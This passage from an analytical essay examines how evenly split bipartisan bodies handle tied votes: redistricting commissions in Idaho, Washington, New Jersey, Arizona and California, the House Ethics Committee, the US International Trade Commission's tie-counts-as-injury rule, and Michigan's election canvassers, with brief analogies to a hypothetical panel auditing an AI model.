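Each 4–2 vote required at least one commissioner to cross party lines. In 2001 three commissioners voted for both maps, but the fourth vote for each map came from a different commissioner, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Commission Chronology*.

### Why Idaho's commission reaches four votes

The most important difference from the FEC is probably that a tie in Idaho gives neither side what it wants. Commissioners who hold out can delay a new map but cannot keep the old one, because population changes have made its districts unlawful.

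The stakes are also lower in Idaho than in Virginia or New York. Republicans have large majorities in the legislature and have held both US House seats since 2011. No plausible map would change which party runs the state, so concessions are easier. Democrats have far more influence with half the seats on a commission than they would if the legislature drew the lines.

In 2021, Idaho's pairs also produced a joint draft with help from nonpartisan staff, instead of starting from rival party maps as Virginia's commissioners had. The method does not deserve all the credit, because Finman and Kane had also worked as a cross-party pair in 2011, and their agreement covered only one region. In 2021 every region had a pair from the start, before either party had a complete map to defend.

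None of these conditions guarantees a result. The original 2011 commission had the same default and much the same politics but failed. Still, the conditions show that a four-vote rule in a six-member body need not produce the FEC's record of deadlock.

### Washington's deal at one minute to midnight

Washington's commission has four voting members, one chosen by each party's leader in each chamber of the legislature, and a chair who does not vote. Adopting a map takes three votes, so each party has a veto. If the commissioners fail to finish by 15 November, the state supreme court takes over.

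On the last evening before their 2021 deadline, Washington's redistricting commissioners spent about 90% of a five-hour public meeting in private, mostly talking in pairs, according to *Watchdogs sue WA redistricting panel over secret deal-making* (Santos, 2021). Only three legislative districts were still in dispute when the meeting began. The commissioners returned shortly before midnight and voted unanimously for a congressional plan at 11:59:28 and a legislative plan at 11:59:47. They did not explain what they had approved.

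The commissioners had no maps to show. Their agreement was verbal, and they later said it set how strongly each of the main swing districts should favour one party. Staff and commissioners turned it into maps after midnight. Paul Graves, a Republican commissioner, said that drawing the maps involved no real decisions. Three legislative staff members told Santos that several different maps would have fitted the deal, and one recalled commissioners and staff settling the boundaries of particular districts in a hotel in the early hours. The staff members' account is easier to believe, because many different boundaries can give a district the same partisan lean.

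Sarah Augustine, the chair, wrote to the state supreme court the next day that the commission had missed its deadline. She enclosed the finished maps and asked the justices to consider them. They asked her for a sworn timeline and on 3 December declined to draw the districts themselves. The Washington Supreme Court's *Order Regarding the Washington State Redistricting Commission's Letter to the Supreme Court* found that the two votes before midnight met the constitutional deadline. The commission had missed a separate legal deadline by emailing its resolution to the legislature at 12:13 a.m., but the court held that it had "substantially complied". The justices reasoned that redistricting is mostly a political question for negotiators to settle, and that rejecting the commission's work would only delay the maps. They gave no opinion on whether the maps were lawful in other respects.

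Idaho had treated its late maps as worthless in 2011. Washington's more lenient approach led to a much shorter delay and spared the court a difficult job, but it also showed future commissioners that they could meet the deadline by voting for an unwritten plan.

The deadline seems to have pushed the commissioners into a deal, though some feared missing it less than others. Republicans accused the Senate Democrats of slowing the talks. Jamie Pedersen, who chaired the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, told Santos that he and his colleagues were probably more comfortable than others with letting the court draw the maps because they worried that the commission's map would violate the Voting Rights Act.

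#### The cost in openness

Two transparency campaigners, Arthur West and the nonprofit Washington Coalition for Open Government, sued. In February 2022 the commission admitted that its members had violated the state's open meetings law. The settlement cost more than $137,000, mostly for the coalition's legal costs, according to the Associated Press' *Washington Redistricting Commission to pay fines, legal costs* (2022). The four commissioners and the chair each agreed to pay $500 and take training in the law. The Daily Herald's *Reform, penalties settle lawsuits over state redistricting* reports that the settlement also bars future commissions from negotiating the framework of a plan in private.

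The coalition originally wanted a judge to throw out the maps. According to Cascade PBS's *WA redistricting panel admits it broke law* (2022), it gave up that goal because the 2022 elections were near and neither the court nor the legislature wanted to reopen the plan. The deadline that encouraged the commissioners to bargain in secret thus also protected the maps from the people who objected to the secrecy.

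Idaho had a much smaller problem that same month. Its commissioners learned that the notice for their 5 November 2021 meeting might not have made the location clear enough, so they repeated all the votes five days later. They had time because they had finished well before their deadline.

Commissioners in both Idaho and Washington relied on cross-party or private talks in pairs. Idaho's pairs wrote a first draft that the public could read and criticise for weeks, while Washington's pairs settled the final terms minutes before the vote. Small-group bargaining may be necessary for a compromise, but the public can check the result only if the members publish it before they vote.

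Washington's maps then ran into the problem Pedersen had described. In August 2023 a federal judge ruled that the legislative map diluted Latino votes in the Yakima Valley, in the centre of the state, and in March 2024 he imposed new boundaries there. All four commissioners had voted for the original map, so neither party felt cheated, but Latino voters in the valley were not represented in the negotiations.

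### Who chooses the tie-breaker

After the 2011 deadlock, Idaho's Republican Party blamed the commission's even split and asked legislators to reconsider it. The Spokesman-Review's *Idaho GOP* (2011) quotes party chairman Norm Semanko, who wanted a commission that would "accurately reflect the political will of the people".

In 2019 a Republican legislator in Idaho proposed a constitutional amendment to add a seventh commissioner and let a simple majority adopt a map. Five statewide officials, including the governor, would choose the new member, according to The Lewiston Tribune's *Push for proposed constitutional amendment prompts protest*. The sponsor said this would end the gridlock. Dawson (2019) points out in *Constitutional Amendment Could Give GOP The Upper Hand In Idaho Redistricting* that Republicans had long held those offices. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Democrats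 called the plan a licence to gerrymander and that the House sent it back to committee.

An odd number of members prevents ties, but a party that chooses the extra member has a majority. New Jersey and Arizona add a neutral member to equal party delegations, and in both states the parties have fought over who that member should be.

#### New Jersey's choice between two maps

New Jersey's congressional redistricting commission has six members from each party, who are supposed to agree on a thirteenth. In 2021 they could not, so the state supreme court chose between the two sides' candidates and appointed John Wallace, a retired justice whom the Democrats had proposed.

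That December each delegation produced its own map, and Wallace voted for the Democrats', which passed 7–6. He said both maps met the commission's standards. He chose the Democratic one because the Republicans' map had won ten years earlier, and he thought it fair for the other party to have a turn.

A tie-breaker who has to pick one of two proposals can encourage compromise, because each side should want its map to look more reasonable than its rival's. But this works only if the tie-breaker chooses between the maps on their merits. If the parties expect to take turns winning, the side whose turn it is can submit the most favourable map the tie-breaker will accept, and the other side gains nothing by being moderate.

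Republicans sued, and in January 2022 the New Jersey Supreme Court asked Wallace for a fuller explanation. He replied that the Democrats' map had done better on partisan fairness. The court dismissed the suit in February because the Republicans had not shown that the map was unlawful, and it did not decide which map was fairer.

Wallace's later reason is better, but he gave it only after the vote and at a court's request. The D.C. Circuit objected to explanations after the fact in the FEC case about Trump's 2020 campaign. In New Jersey, the delay mattered less legally because the court was reviewing the map, not the quality of Wallace's reasoning. The delay may have mattered more to Republicans, who had already heard him say that it was the Democrats' turn.

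The state draws its legislative districts separately, through ten party appointees and an eleventh member whom the chief justice appoints if the ten cannot agree. Philip Carchman, a retired judge, was the eleventh member for the 2022 map. The commission passed a compromise map 9–2 rather than choosing between two party maps. Even with a neutral member who could break a tie, the parties had reason to negotiate, since neither could be sure how he would vote.

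#### Arizona's independent chair

Arizona's voters created their commission in 2000. Legislative leaders choose two Republicans and two Democrats, who then pick a chair from outside both parties. All five must come from a list drawn up by the panel that normally vets candidates for judgeships. Adopting a map takes three votes, so if the parties disagree, the chair decides.

In 2011 Republicans accused the chair, Colleen Mathis, of favouring the Democrats. In November Governor Jan Brewer, a Republican, dismissed her for alleged misconduct, with the required approval of two-thirds of the state Senate. The Arizona Supreme Court reinstated her about two weeks later. Under the state constitution, a governor can remove a commissioner only for serious failings, such as gross misconduct or substantial neglect of duty, a protection that FEC commissioners do not have. The court found that Brewer had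 not shown any such failing.

The legislature then tried to end the commission's power over congressional maps, arguing that the US Constitution gave that job to legislatures. The US Supreme Court ruled against it five to four in 2015.

Before the next redistricting cycle, the dispute shifted to the panel that lists the candidates for the commission. The governor appoints the panel's members, and Democrats complained that Doug Ducey, Brewer's Republican successor, had stacked it. In December 2021 the new chair, Erika Neuberg, joined the two Republicans in a 3–2 vote for the congressional map. Republicans won six of the state's nine seats the following year, whereas Democrats had won five in 2012, the first election under the map that Mathis supported.

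These results explain why each party cares so much about who becomes chair, since the chair's vote can decide the outcome when the four party members split evenly. They do not prove that either chair was biased, because voters' preferences changed and a chair who finds one proposal better has to side with its supporters.

The same would be true of a fifth auditor who broke ties on a team split between two political factions. If the company that built the AI model or a government department that wanted to use it chose that auditor, the team would be no more independent than that auditor.

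California avoids some of this by limiting party leaders' role in choosing commissioners. The state auditor's office screens applicants, legislative leaders may strike some names, and a lottery picks the first eight commissioners, who choose the other six. The commission has five Democrats, five Republicans and four members from neither party. A map needs at least three votes from each of the three groups, so any group can block it. All 14 commissioners voted for the maps in December 2021. California's legislature is heavily Democratic, which may have given Republican commissioners reason to value a process they could influence. Even so, the vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that more vetoes always bring more deadlock.

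### How the commissions compare

| State | Members | Votes needed | Result in the 2021 cycle | Who drew the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Three from each party | Four | 6–0 for the legislature, 4–2 for Congress | The commission |
| Washington | Two from each party and a nonvoting chair | Three | Unanimous, seconds before the deadline | The commission; a federal court later redrew some legislative districts |
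| New Jersey, Congress | Six from each party and a neutral member | Seven | 7–6 | The Democratic delegation |
| New Jersey, legislature | Five from each party and a neutral member | Six | 9–2 | The commission |
| Arizona | Two from each party and an independent chair | Three | 3–2 for Congress | The commission |
| California | Five from each party and four others | Nine, with three from each group | 14–0 | The commission; the state replaced the congressional map in 2025 |
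| Virginia | Eight from each party | Six of eight legislators and six of eight citizens | No plan | Two special masters, for the state supreme court |
| New York | Ten, who split 5–5 | Seven | Two rival plans, no agreement | The legislature, then a special master; the legislature again for Congress from 2024 |

Every commission in the table that had a neutral voting member finished its maps. Of the four without one, two finished and two did not. Missouri also had mixed results in the same cycle, with separate evenly balanced commissions for its House and Senate maps. The House commission agreed on a map, but the Senate commission deadlocked, and a panel of judges drew the Senate map. These are too few cases to estimate how often each design works, and the states differ in more than their voting rules.

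Finishing a map is also little evidence of its quality. Wang and Sippy judged commissions by partisan bias, but voters may also care how close the races are.

Studies disagree about whether commissions draw more competitive districts than legislatures do. Carson, Crespin and Williamson (2014), in *Reevaluating the Effects of Redistricting on Electoral Competition, 1972–2012*, found that US House races were closer in districts drawn by commissions or courts than in districts drawn by legislatures. Henderson, Hamel and Goldzimer (2018), in *Gerrymandering Incumbency*, compared real maps with computer-simulated alternatives and found that independent commissions protected incumbents about as much as legislatures did.

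The simulations are probably the fairer comparison, because they account for where voters live. A state whose parties are evenly matched will have some close races whoever draws its districts, so a direct comparison can overstate the commission's effect. Some of the safe seats on a commission's map come from geography, though commissioners may also protect incumbents to win votes from both sides. Washington's verbal deal was largely about how safe its swing districts should be, and each party could veto a map that put too many of its own seats at risk.

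## The House Ethics Committee: tied votes on publishing a finding

The House Ethics Committee investigates members and staff of the US House of Representatives and can recommend that the House punish them. It has five members from each party. The committee can finish an investigation and keep the results secret, whereas a redistricting commission has to publish a map to do its job. In November 2024 the committee split along party lines over whether to release a report on Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman whom Donald Trump had chosen as attorney general. It released the report a month later.

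### What takes six votes

The House Ethics Committee is the only standing House committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, according to its *Summary of Activities One Hundred Eighteenth Congress* (2025). Its chair comes from the majority party, and the senior member from the other party is the ranking member. House rules require a nonpartisan professional staff, whose members must each be approved by a majority of the committee and may not take part in campaigns for Congress or the presidency.

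The committee may not issue a report on a member's conduct unless a majority of its members approve, according to a rule it reprinted in 2006, when it was called the House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct. Approval takes six votes even if some members are absent, so each party has a veto. Subcommittees of two Democrats and two Republicans conduct investigations and need three votes to issue a subpoena or bring formal charges.

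The secrecy rules give each party a second veto. Under Budget Counsel's *House Rules and Manual*, an unofficial copy of the rules from about 2015, the committee meets in private unless a majority opens the meeting, and publishing the result of a private vote also takes a majority. Normally only the chair and the ranking member may speak publicly about a case, after consulting each other. The public might therefore never learn that the committee had deadlocked.

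The default is different when the committee receives a formal complaint. If the chair and ranking member accept it as valid and the committee doesn't dispose of it in time, they must send it to an investigative subcommittee. But either of them can put the question on the agenda, and then an investigation needs a majority, so a party can still stop a case, though it has to force a vote.

Republicans reversed this default in January 2005, so that a complaint lapsed if the committee could not agree on it within 45 days. Democrats on the committee refused to let it organise under the new rules, and in April the House restored the old rules.

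### The Gaetz report

The committee began investigating Gaetz in April 2021, according to JURIST's *US House blocks release of ethics report on former congressman Matt Gaetz* (2024). It paused the investigation at the Justice Department's request and resumed it in 2023, after prosecutors decided not to charge him. Good Morning America listed the allegations as sexual misconduct, illicit drug use, sharing inappropriate images on the House floor, misusing state identification records, converting campaign funds to personal use, and accepting a bribe or improper gift. Gaetz denied wrongdoing.

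On 13 November 2024 Trump announced that he would nominate Gaetz, who resigned his House seat that day. The committee can investigate only current members and staff, so his resignation raised the question of whether it could still publish its findings. According to Axios' *House Ethics Committee votes against releasing Matt Gaetz report* (2024), Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, argued that publishing a report on a former member would break precedent. But the precedent was less clear, since in 1987, for example, the committee had released a report on William Boner after he left Congress.

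The committee voted on three proposals on 20 November, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). A proposal to release the report failed with no Republican support, and a proposal to release only the exhibits also failed on party lines. The third, to finish the report, passed with votes from Democrats and some Republicans.

Most of this became public because the two leaders disagreed about how to describe the meeting. The chair, Michael Guest, told reporters there had been no agreement to release the report. The ranking member, Susan Wild, felt compelled to respond to his account, and said that the committee had voted and that its members were evenly divided by party (Michigan Public, 2024). An anonymous source described the vote on the exhibits.

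Gaetz withdrew from consideration the next day. On 5 December the committee met again without announcing a decision, and Democrats asked the full House to force publication. The House voted 206–198 to send one resolution to the Ethics Committee, which had already deadlocked on the question. Tom McClintock was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats. A second resolution, to preserve and release the committee's records, failed 204–198.

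Later that month the committee voted in secret to publish, and the report came out on 23 December. The committee found substantial evidence that Gaetz had paid women for sex, had sex with a 17-year-old girl in 2017, used illegal drugs and accepted gifts that broke House rules. It did not find that he had broken the federal law against sex trafficking. Gaetz continued to deny wrongdoing.

#### Why the votes changed

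At least one Republican must have joined the Democrats, since the report needed six votes. The committee did not publish how each member voted, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork.

Voting to publish was politically easier in December than in November, when it would have meant voting against the president-elect's nominee for attorney general. By December, Gaetz was no longer a nominee, and the report was finished. Guest had said before the November vote that he had reservations about releasing an incomplete document. Some Republicans may have shared this concern, which would explain why they voted in November to complete the report but not to release it.

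Nothing suggests that members changed their minds about the evidence. In his statement for the members who opposed publication, Guest did not dispute the findings. He objected that the committee had, for the first time since 2006, published a report on someone outside its jurisdiction.

The delay mattered even though the committee eventually published the report. If Gaetz had stayed in contention, senators might have had to vote on his nomination without the report, which some Republican senators had already asked to see. Under a similar rule, an audit team's finding about an AI model could stay secret until after a government department had decided whether to use the model.

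### An outside office with its own tied board

A different rule covers cases that the Office of Congressional Conduct refers to the committee. The office reviews allegations but cannot punish anyone. The House created it in March 2008 as the Office of Congressional Ethics and, according to the office, renamed it on 3 January 2025.

The House created the office after years in which few complaints reached the committee. In 1997 the House restricted complaints from people outside Congress, and for about seven years the two parties mostly kept an informal truce not to file complaints against each other's members. A mutual veto hardly matters if neither side files a complaint. The office accepts information from the public, which made such a truce harder to keep.

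The office has an evenly balanced board too. As Straus (2024), in *House Office of Congressional Ethics*, explains, the Speaker and the minority leader each appoint three of its six members. Current members of the House, federal employees and lobbyists cannot serve. The resolution that created the office set a different voting threshold for each stage:

- A preliminary review starts only if at least one board member appointed by each side asks for it.
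- Three votes are enough to continue to a full review, so one side's appointees can keep a case going without the other's.
- Recommending either further review or dismissal takes four votes.

If the board splits 3–3 at the end of its review, it still sends the case and the evidence to the committee, with a statement that the matter is unresolved because of a tie.

The office cannot open investigations without a board, a weakness similar to the FEC's. Roll Call's *After delay, Johnson appoints ethics watchdog board members* (2025) reports that the office had no board for the first four months of 2025, until Johnson named his appointees in May. It has since resumed work. The Office of Congressional Conduct's *Third Quarter 2025 Report* (2025) lists three referrals to the committee between July and September, two of them recommending further review.

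### Publication unless the committee acts

Under clause 3(b)(8) of House Rule XI, the chair "shall make public the written report and findings" of the board after the committee has had the referral for 45 calendar days or five legislative days, whichever is later. The committee can delay this once, for another period of the same length, either by a vote or by a joint decision of the chair and ranking member, so one party cannot delay publication by itself.

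The table shows what happens when the board has recommended further review.

| What the committee does | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| Ties, or makes no decision | The board's report and findings, when the time runs out |
| Votes to delay | The same documents, after one more period |
| Dismisses the case | The same documents, because the dismissal contradicts the board |
| Creates an investigative subcommittee | The subcommittee's existence at once; the board's report after a year if the subcommittee has not finished |
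| Waits for prosecutors at their request | The board's report, but not its detailed findings |

If the board tied or recommended dismissal, the committee can keep the documents secret by voting by majority to dismiss the case. A tied committee vote still leads to publication.

These rules did not apply to the Gaetz investigation because the committee had opened it itself. The publication rule covers only the outside office's documents, not the committee's own conclusions. The ten members therefore work under opposite publication defaults, depending on whether the outside office referred the case or the committee opened it.

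The committee received a referral about Lance Gooden, a Republican from Texas, on 10 June 2026 and extended its review on 27 July. It published the office's findings and Gooden's response on 9 November, according to the House Ethics Committee's *Statement of the Chairman and Ranking Member of the Committee on Ethics* (2026). A second 45-day period would have ended in September. The later date probably reflects the House's limited schedule before the midterms, or its practice of avoiding such announcements close to an election.

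The committee had to release the office's report on Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, a Florida Democrat, because its subcommittee had not finished investigating within a year of the referral, according to Florida Politics' *Ethics report* (2025). The board had found probable cause to believe that she accepted campaign contributions linked to official actions, but recommended dismissing two other allegations. She denied wrongdoing.

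### Whether the rule changed the committee's behaviour

The most severe punishments are the easiest to count. In the 12 years before the office opened in January 2009, the House punished two members after ethics investigations, reprimanding Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997 and expelling James Traficant in 2002. It has since punished at least five: Charles Rangel, Laura Richardson, David Schweikert, George Santos and Chuck Edwards. The rate rose from about one every six years to about one every three and a half.

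Those numbers are too small to show that the publication rule caused the increase. The Rangel investigation began in 2008, before the office opened, and Traficant's case began with a criminal conviction. A 2007 House rule also required the committee to open an investigation when a member faced criminal charges, or explain why it had not. Public Citizen, which had campaigned for an independent ethics office, argued in 2014 that discipline had become much more common since 2009, but its count included milder rebukes that never reached the House floor.

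The committee's list of sexual misconduct investigations is another partial measure. It covers 14 Democrats and 12 Republicans since 1976, and at least half of the investigations date from the past decade, according to Newsmax's *House Panel Releases List of Sex Misconduct Cases* (2026). The committee attributes the increase to a more aggressive approach. Most of the increase came well after 2008, so the #MeToo movement, which led Congress in 2018 to change how it handles harassment complaints, is a more likely cause than the publication rule.

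Equal membership has not stopped the committee from acting against either party. In August 2026 it recommended censuring Edwards, a North Carolina Republican, for his conduct towards two young women on his staff, as The Spokesman-Review's *Ethics panel urges censure of Chuck Edwards for ‘beyond inappropriate’ behavior* reported. The recommendation needed at least one Republican vote. Edwards disputed the findings. Most of the committee's cases concern what a particular person did, which evidence can settle more easily than the FEC's disputes over the law.

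The rule's effect on public knowledge is clearer than its effect on punishment. Without it, voters would have learned about the Gooden and Cherfilus-McCormick findings only if the committee chose to release them or someone leaked them.

### Accusations that become public before anyone proves them

Members have objected to the office since its early years because it publishes allegations that the committee has not judged. In 2011 Mel Watt, a Democrat whom the office had investigated without finding against him, tried to cut its budget by 40%, but the House rejected the cut. In January 2017 House Republicans voted privately to put the office under the committee's control and stop it from releasing information to the public. Supporters of the plan said they wanted better protection for the accused, but Republicans dropped it within a day after a public backlash.

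In November 2025 the committee released the office's findings about Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, and the allegations followed him through an unsuccessful Senate campaign. He called the investigation a "nothingburger". A year later the committee concluded that his congressional office had improperly paid an intern who was in a relationship with his chief of staff, and Collins agreed to repay $2,880. The committee did not find enough evidence for a separate allegation about travel costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Congressional ethics probe finds Mike Collins improperly paid intern* (2026). Voters therefore heard both allegations before the election, and the committee upheld only one of them afterward.

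The committee tries to limit the damage by publishing the member's response and a warning that further review does not mean a violation occurred. Both precautions are reasonable, but a warning at the end of a press release probably reaches fewer people than the accusation.

Disclosure can also harm witnesses. In March 2026 Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, proposed that the House require the committee to publish its records on sexual misconduct. Guest and the new ranking member, Mark DeSaulnier, objected that publishing interview transcripts and unfinished work could retraumatise victims and discourage witnesses, who often speak only in confidence. The House voted 357–65 to send the proposal to the committee, which in effect killed it (Barron, 2026, *House Kills Mace Effort to Release Misconduct Reports*). Mace accused both parties of colluding to protect predators.

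The concern about witnesses is serious, and it applies much more to raw transcripts than to a finished report. But Mace had identified a limit of party balance, which protects each party from the other and does little when members of both would prefer to keep something secret.

### When the accused leaves Congress

The Gaetz vote did not create a rule requiring the committee to publish reports on former members. In April 2026 Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, resigned over sexual misconduct allegations, and the committee lost jurisdiction over them. Swalwell denied the allegations against him. Resigning early enough can therefore end a case without a vote, and the committee has said some matters left its jurisdiction this way.

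In November 2026 the committee hurried to finish several cases before members left office in January. It found misconduct by Collins, the Texas Republican Troy Nehls and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez (Santaliz, 2026, *House Ethics finds misconduct by three outgoing lawmakers*). Gomez had already lost his seat to another Democrat. The committee found substantial evidence that he had made unwelcome sexual advances towards a House staff member. He said the contact was consensual and announced that he would resign on 1 December.

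The committee acknowledged that the House probably did not have time to punish Gomez but published its report anyway as a warning to other members, according to Hindustan Times' *Democratic Lawmaker to Quit After Allegation of Sexual Misconduct*. The article notes that the committee had withheld some past reports after members lost re-election. Unlike Gaetz in 2024, Gomez still held his seat when the report came out, so its release did not settle what the committee would do about a member who had already left.

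## The International Trade Commission and Michigan's canvassers: ties that do not block

When the House Ethics Committee ties on a case from the outside ethics office, the public may get to read the evidence, but the accused goes unpunished. At the US International Trade Commission (ITC), by contrast, a tie legally counts as a yes. If the six commissioners split 3–3 on whether imports have harmed an American industry, importers may have to pay extra duties.

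Michigan's Board of State Canvassers, which certifies elections and ballot petitions, has an ordinary mutual veto. But much of its work is so mechanical that a court can order the members to do it, as the Michigan Supreme Court did in 2022, within eight days of a deadlock.

### How the ITC decides a case

The ITC has the same party limits and appointment process as the FEC. Under the U.S. Code's *Organization of Commission*, the president also chooses the chair, who must come from a different party than the previous chair.

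The ITC and the Commerce Department share cases on unfair imports. A foreign company "dumps" goods when it sells them in the United States for less than fair value, usually less than it charges at home. Featherstone and Lyons explain in *Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Investigations* that Commerce decides whether a company has dumped its goods or a foreign government has subsidised them. The ITC decides whether the imports have materially injured an American industry, threaten to do so, or have held back a new one. If both agencies say yes, the government can charge duties to offset the unfair advantage, but if the ITC says no, the case ends.

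ITC staff start investigating as soon as an American company or union files a petition. They send companies mandatory questionnaires, check financial records and visit factories. The commissioners vote after 45 days on whether to continue, and again at the end. At the FEC, three commissioners can stop a case before anyone gathers evidence, but at the ITC even the first vote follows some investigation.

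The law treats a tie differently depending on what the commissioners are deciding.

| Decision | What happens if the commissioners split evenly |
|---|---|
| Whether to open an investigation or hold hearings, where the ITC has a choice | It goes ahead |
| Whether dumped or subsidised imports have injured an industry | The vote counts as a finding of injury |
| Whether fairly traded imports have surged enough to cause serious injury | The president may adopt either side's answer |
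| What to do about such a surge | The president may choose one side's remedy, and Congress can then vote to replace it with the other's |

The last two rows describe safeguard cases, which give an industry temporary relief from imports even if nobody has traded unfairly. Their tie rule dates from 1953. The Senate Finance Committee's *Trade Agreements Extension Act of 1953* (1953) noted that the bill the committee had received would have added members to the commission. Congress instead let the president accept the findings of either half of a tied commission, according to the committee's *Trade Agreements Extension Bill of 1953* (1953).

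The difference between the rules probably reflects who makes the final decision. In a safeguard case, the president decides whether to grant relief, so he can also settle a disagreement among his advisers. In a dumping case, duties normally follow from the two agencies' findings, so Congress had to choose which side would win a tie.

### The wind tower case

In February 2013 the ITC voted on wind towers imported from China and Vietnam. *Siemens Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2015), a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, describes the split. Two commissioners found that the imports had injured American manufacturers, and a third, Dean Pinkert, found only a threat of injury. The other three found neither.

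All six commissioners had the same evidence. The imported towers cost more than American ones after delivery, but the gap was shrinking, and imports in the first half of 2012 were almost three times as high as a year earlier. The first two commissioners concluded that buyers were using the imports to hold down American prices. The three who voted no saw no proof of this. They also doubted that China's spare factory capacity would lead to more exports, because those factories had not yet qualified under US standards and were badly placed for shipping.

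Siemens, which imported the towers, argued that the vote was not a tie because four of the six commissioners had found no present injury. The court disagreed because the law counts a finding of either present injury or threat of injury as a yes vote.

Siemens also challenged the findings themselves. Judges uphold an ITC finding if "substantial evidence" supports it, which means more than a scintilla but not necessarily most of the evidence. The court examined the injury and threat findings separately and upheld both. It accepted that people could draw opposite conclusions from the same record, so a finding of no injury might well have survived review, and in that sense the tie rule decided the case.

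Because only two commissioners had found present injury, the duties applied only to imports after the decision.

#### How courts treat the tie rule

Legal challenges to the tie-vote rule have failed. In *Metallverken Nederland BV v. US* (1989), a case about brass from Japan and the Netherlands, the Court of International Trade held that the rule was constitutional. Indonesia later complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements require "special care" in cases based only on a threat of injury. *Tie Votes at the ITC* (2015) quotes Indonesia's argument that a law turning ties into findings shows no such care. A WTO panel rejected the claim in December 2017.

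Courts do send tied cases back more often. Lyons (2009), in *Judicial Review of ITC Material Injury Determinations*, reviewed 226 court decisions from 1980 to mid-2008. Judges sent the case back to the ITC in 38% of them, at almost the same rate for findings for and against injury. But they were almost twice as likely to send a case back after an even split as after a unanimous vote. This is weak evidence that the rule leads to bad findings, because tied cases may be harder and a few disputes produced several decisions each. Courts sent back the brass case and another 3–3 case, about industrial belts, and the ITC found injury again in both, by 4–2 and 5–1.

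In a case about Swedish steel pipes, the ITC originally found no injury by three votes to two. By the time a court sent the case back, one commissioner from each side had left. The three who remained kept their original views, and a new member voted to find injury. According to *Trent Tube Div., Crucible Materials Corp. v. Avesta Sandvik Tube AB*, the 2–2 tie reversed the original finding.

### Party and the tie rule

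Nobody appears to have published a full count of ITC ties. In Lyons's list of court decisions up to mid-1993, only the brass and belt investigations are recorded as 3–3. One reason there are so few is that the commission often voted with three or five members, which made a tie impossible. The ITC's quorum is a majority of the commissioners in office, so vacancies don't shut it down as they do the FEC.

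Vacancies can still change the result. In 2017 the ITC voted 3–2 against duties on Chinese truck and bus tyres. Pinkert had not taken part, according to the European Rubber Journal's *Changed vote makes difference in ITC decision*. He had voted for duties on Chinese car tyres two years earlier, and if he had done the same for truck tyres, the 3–3 tie would have counted as a finding of injury. The Court of International Trade sent the case back, and in January 2019 the ITC found injury by 3–2.

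*In Tie Vote, ITC Find U.S. Producers Are Injured* (Inside U.S. Trade) reported that the 2015 vote on car tyres split 3–3 along party lines. The three Democrats voted for duties, and the tie gave the United Steelworkers union a victory. The Commerce Department had already calculated rates to offset Chinese subsidies, including 20.73% for one manufacturer and 100.77% for another (European Rubber Journal, 2015). Ikenson (2015), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, complained that ties go to the protectionists.

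The wind tower vote also followed party lines, but some earlier ties did not. In the Swedish pipe case, each side had one Republican and one Democrat. In the brass case, the three who voted for duties included a Republican and a Democrat.

Aquilante (2018), in *Undeflected Pressure*, studied 2,608 commissioners' votes in final dumping decisions from 1989 to 2010. Democratic appointees were about 13 percentage points more likely than Republican ones to vote for duties in the same case. Commissioners also seemed to respond to senators, since Democratic appointees were more likely to favour duties when the industry was a major employer in the home states of Democrats on the Senate's trade subcommittee. The interests of the Senate as a whole made no clear difference, which suggests the subcommittee had particular influence.

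Party explained only part of how commissioners voted. More than half of the votes came from unanimous cases, and about two-thirds of all votes favoured duties. Aquilante quotes former commissioner Deanna Okun as saying the job was "not a political role".

Aquilante also found a larger gap between the parties, about 20 points, in cases where commissioners disagreed, and suggests that pressure works better when a single vote matters more. But excluding unanimous cases would widen the gap even without any pressure, because the two parties' appointees vote identically in those cases.

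None of this establishes whether the tie rule changes how commissioners vote, but the rule does change whose vote is decisive. If the other five have split 3–2 against duties, the sixth commissioner can impose them by voting yes, whereas under the FEC's rule that vote would not change the outcome. A commissioner who favours duties therefore needs only two allies and has no reason to bargain for a fourth vote. Testing whether this affects voting would require comparing votes before and after a change in the rule, and no such comparison seems to exist.

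### The cost of counting a tie as a yes

The ITC's rule protects American manufacturers from a deadlock, but it also makes wrongful findings of harm more likely. Suppose some imports did no harm, and each of six commissioners independently has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that they did. At least four will make the mistake about 7% of the time, and at least three about 26%. Counting a tie as a finding of harm therefore makes a wrongful finding more than three times as likely.

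If the imports did cause harm, and each commissioner has a 30% chance of missing it, the figures swap. A four-vote rule misses the harm about 26% of the time, and the ITC's rule about 7%. Real commissioners read the same staff report and may share a party's views on trade, so their errors aren't independent and the example shows only the direction of the trade-off.

The rule also removes the protection that equal party seats provide at the FEC, because three commissioners from one party can impose duties without a vote from the other. Smith names the ITC as another federal agency with an even number of commissioners, but his defence of ties as a safeguard against partisan abuse applies only if a tie stops the case. Partisan findings are less dangerous in trade cases because the losers are usually importers and foreign manufacturers, not the other party's candidates.

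Vacancies can remove the balance. Only four commissioners voted on how to review duties on sodium nitrite (USITC, 2024), and the three Democrats outvoted the one Republican.

An audit team split between two factions, A and B, would be closer to the FEC's position. If a tie counted as a finding of hidden loyalty, B's two auditors could accuse a model of favouring A's leader over the objections of A's two auditors. A's auditors could do the same to B. Some accusations would be true, but outsiders might stop taking any of them seriously.

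### Certifying Michigan's 2020 election

Michigan's state board of canvassers has two Republicans and two Democrats, whom the governor appoints from names the parties put forward. The board can act only if at least one member from each party agrees. County boards, which also have two members from each party, certify local results first.

In November 2020 Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Michigan by about 154,000 votes. On 17 November the canvassers in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, split 2–2 on certifying the county's results. After hours of angry public comment, the two Republicans changed their votes. Trump phoned them that evening. The next day they signed statements trying to withdraw their votes, but it was too late.

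The state board met on 23 November. Republican leaders wanted it to wait two weeks for an audit of Wayne County. Aaron Van Langevelde, one of the Republican members, said the law gave the board no power to do anything but certify the counties' figures, and he voted with the two Democrats. The other Republican, Norman Shinkle, abstained.

If Van Langevelde had also abstained, the board could not have certified the result. A court would probably have ordered it to certify, because the margin was large and the board had no authority to investigate fraud. But the Electoral College was due to meet three weeks later, and a lawsuit would have given Trump's supporters more time to pressure legislators.

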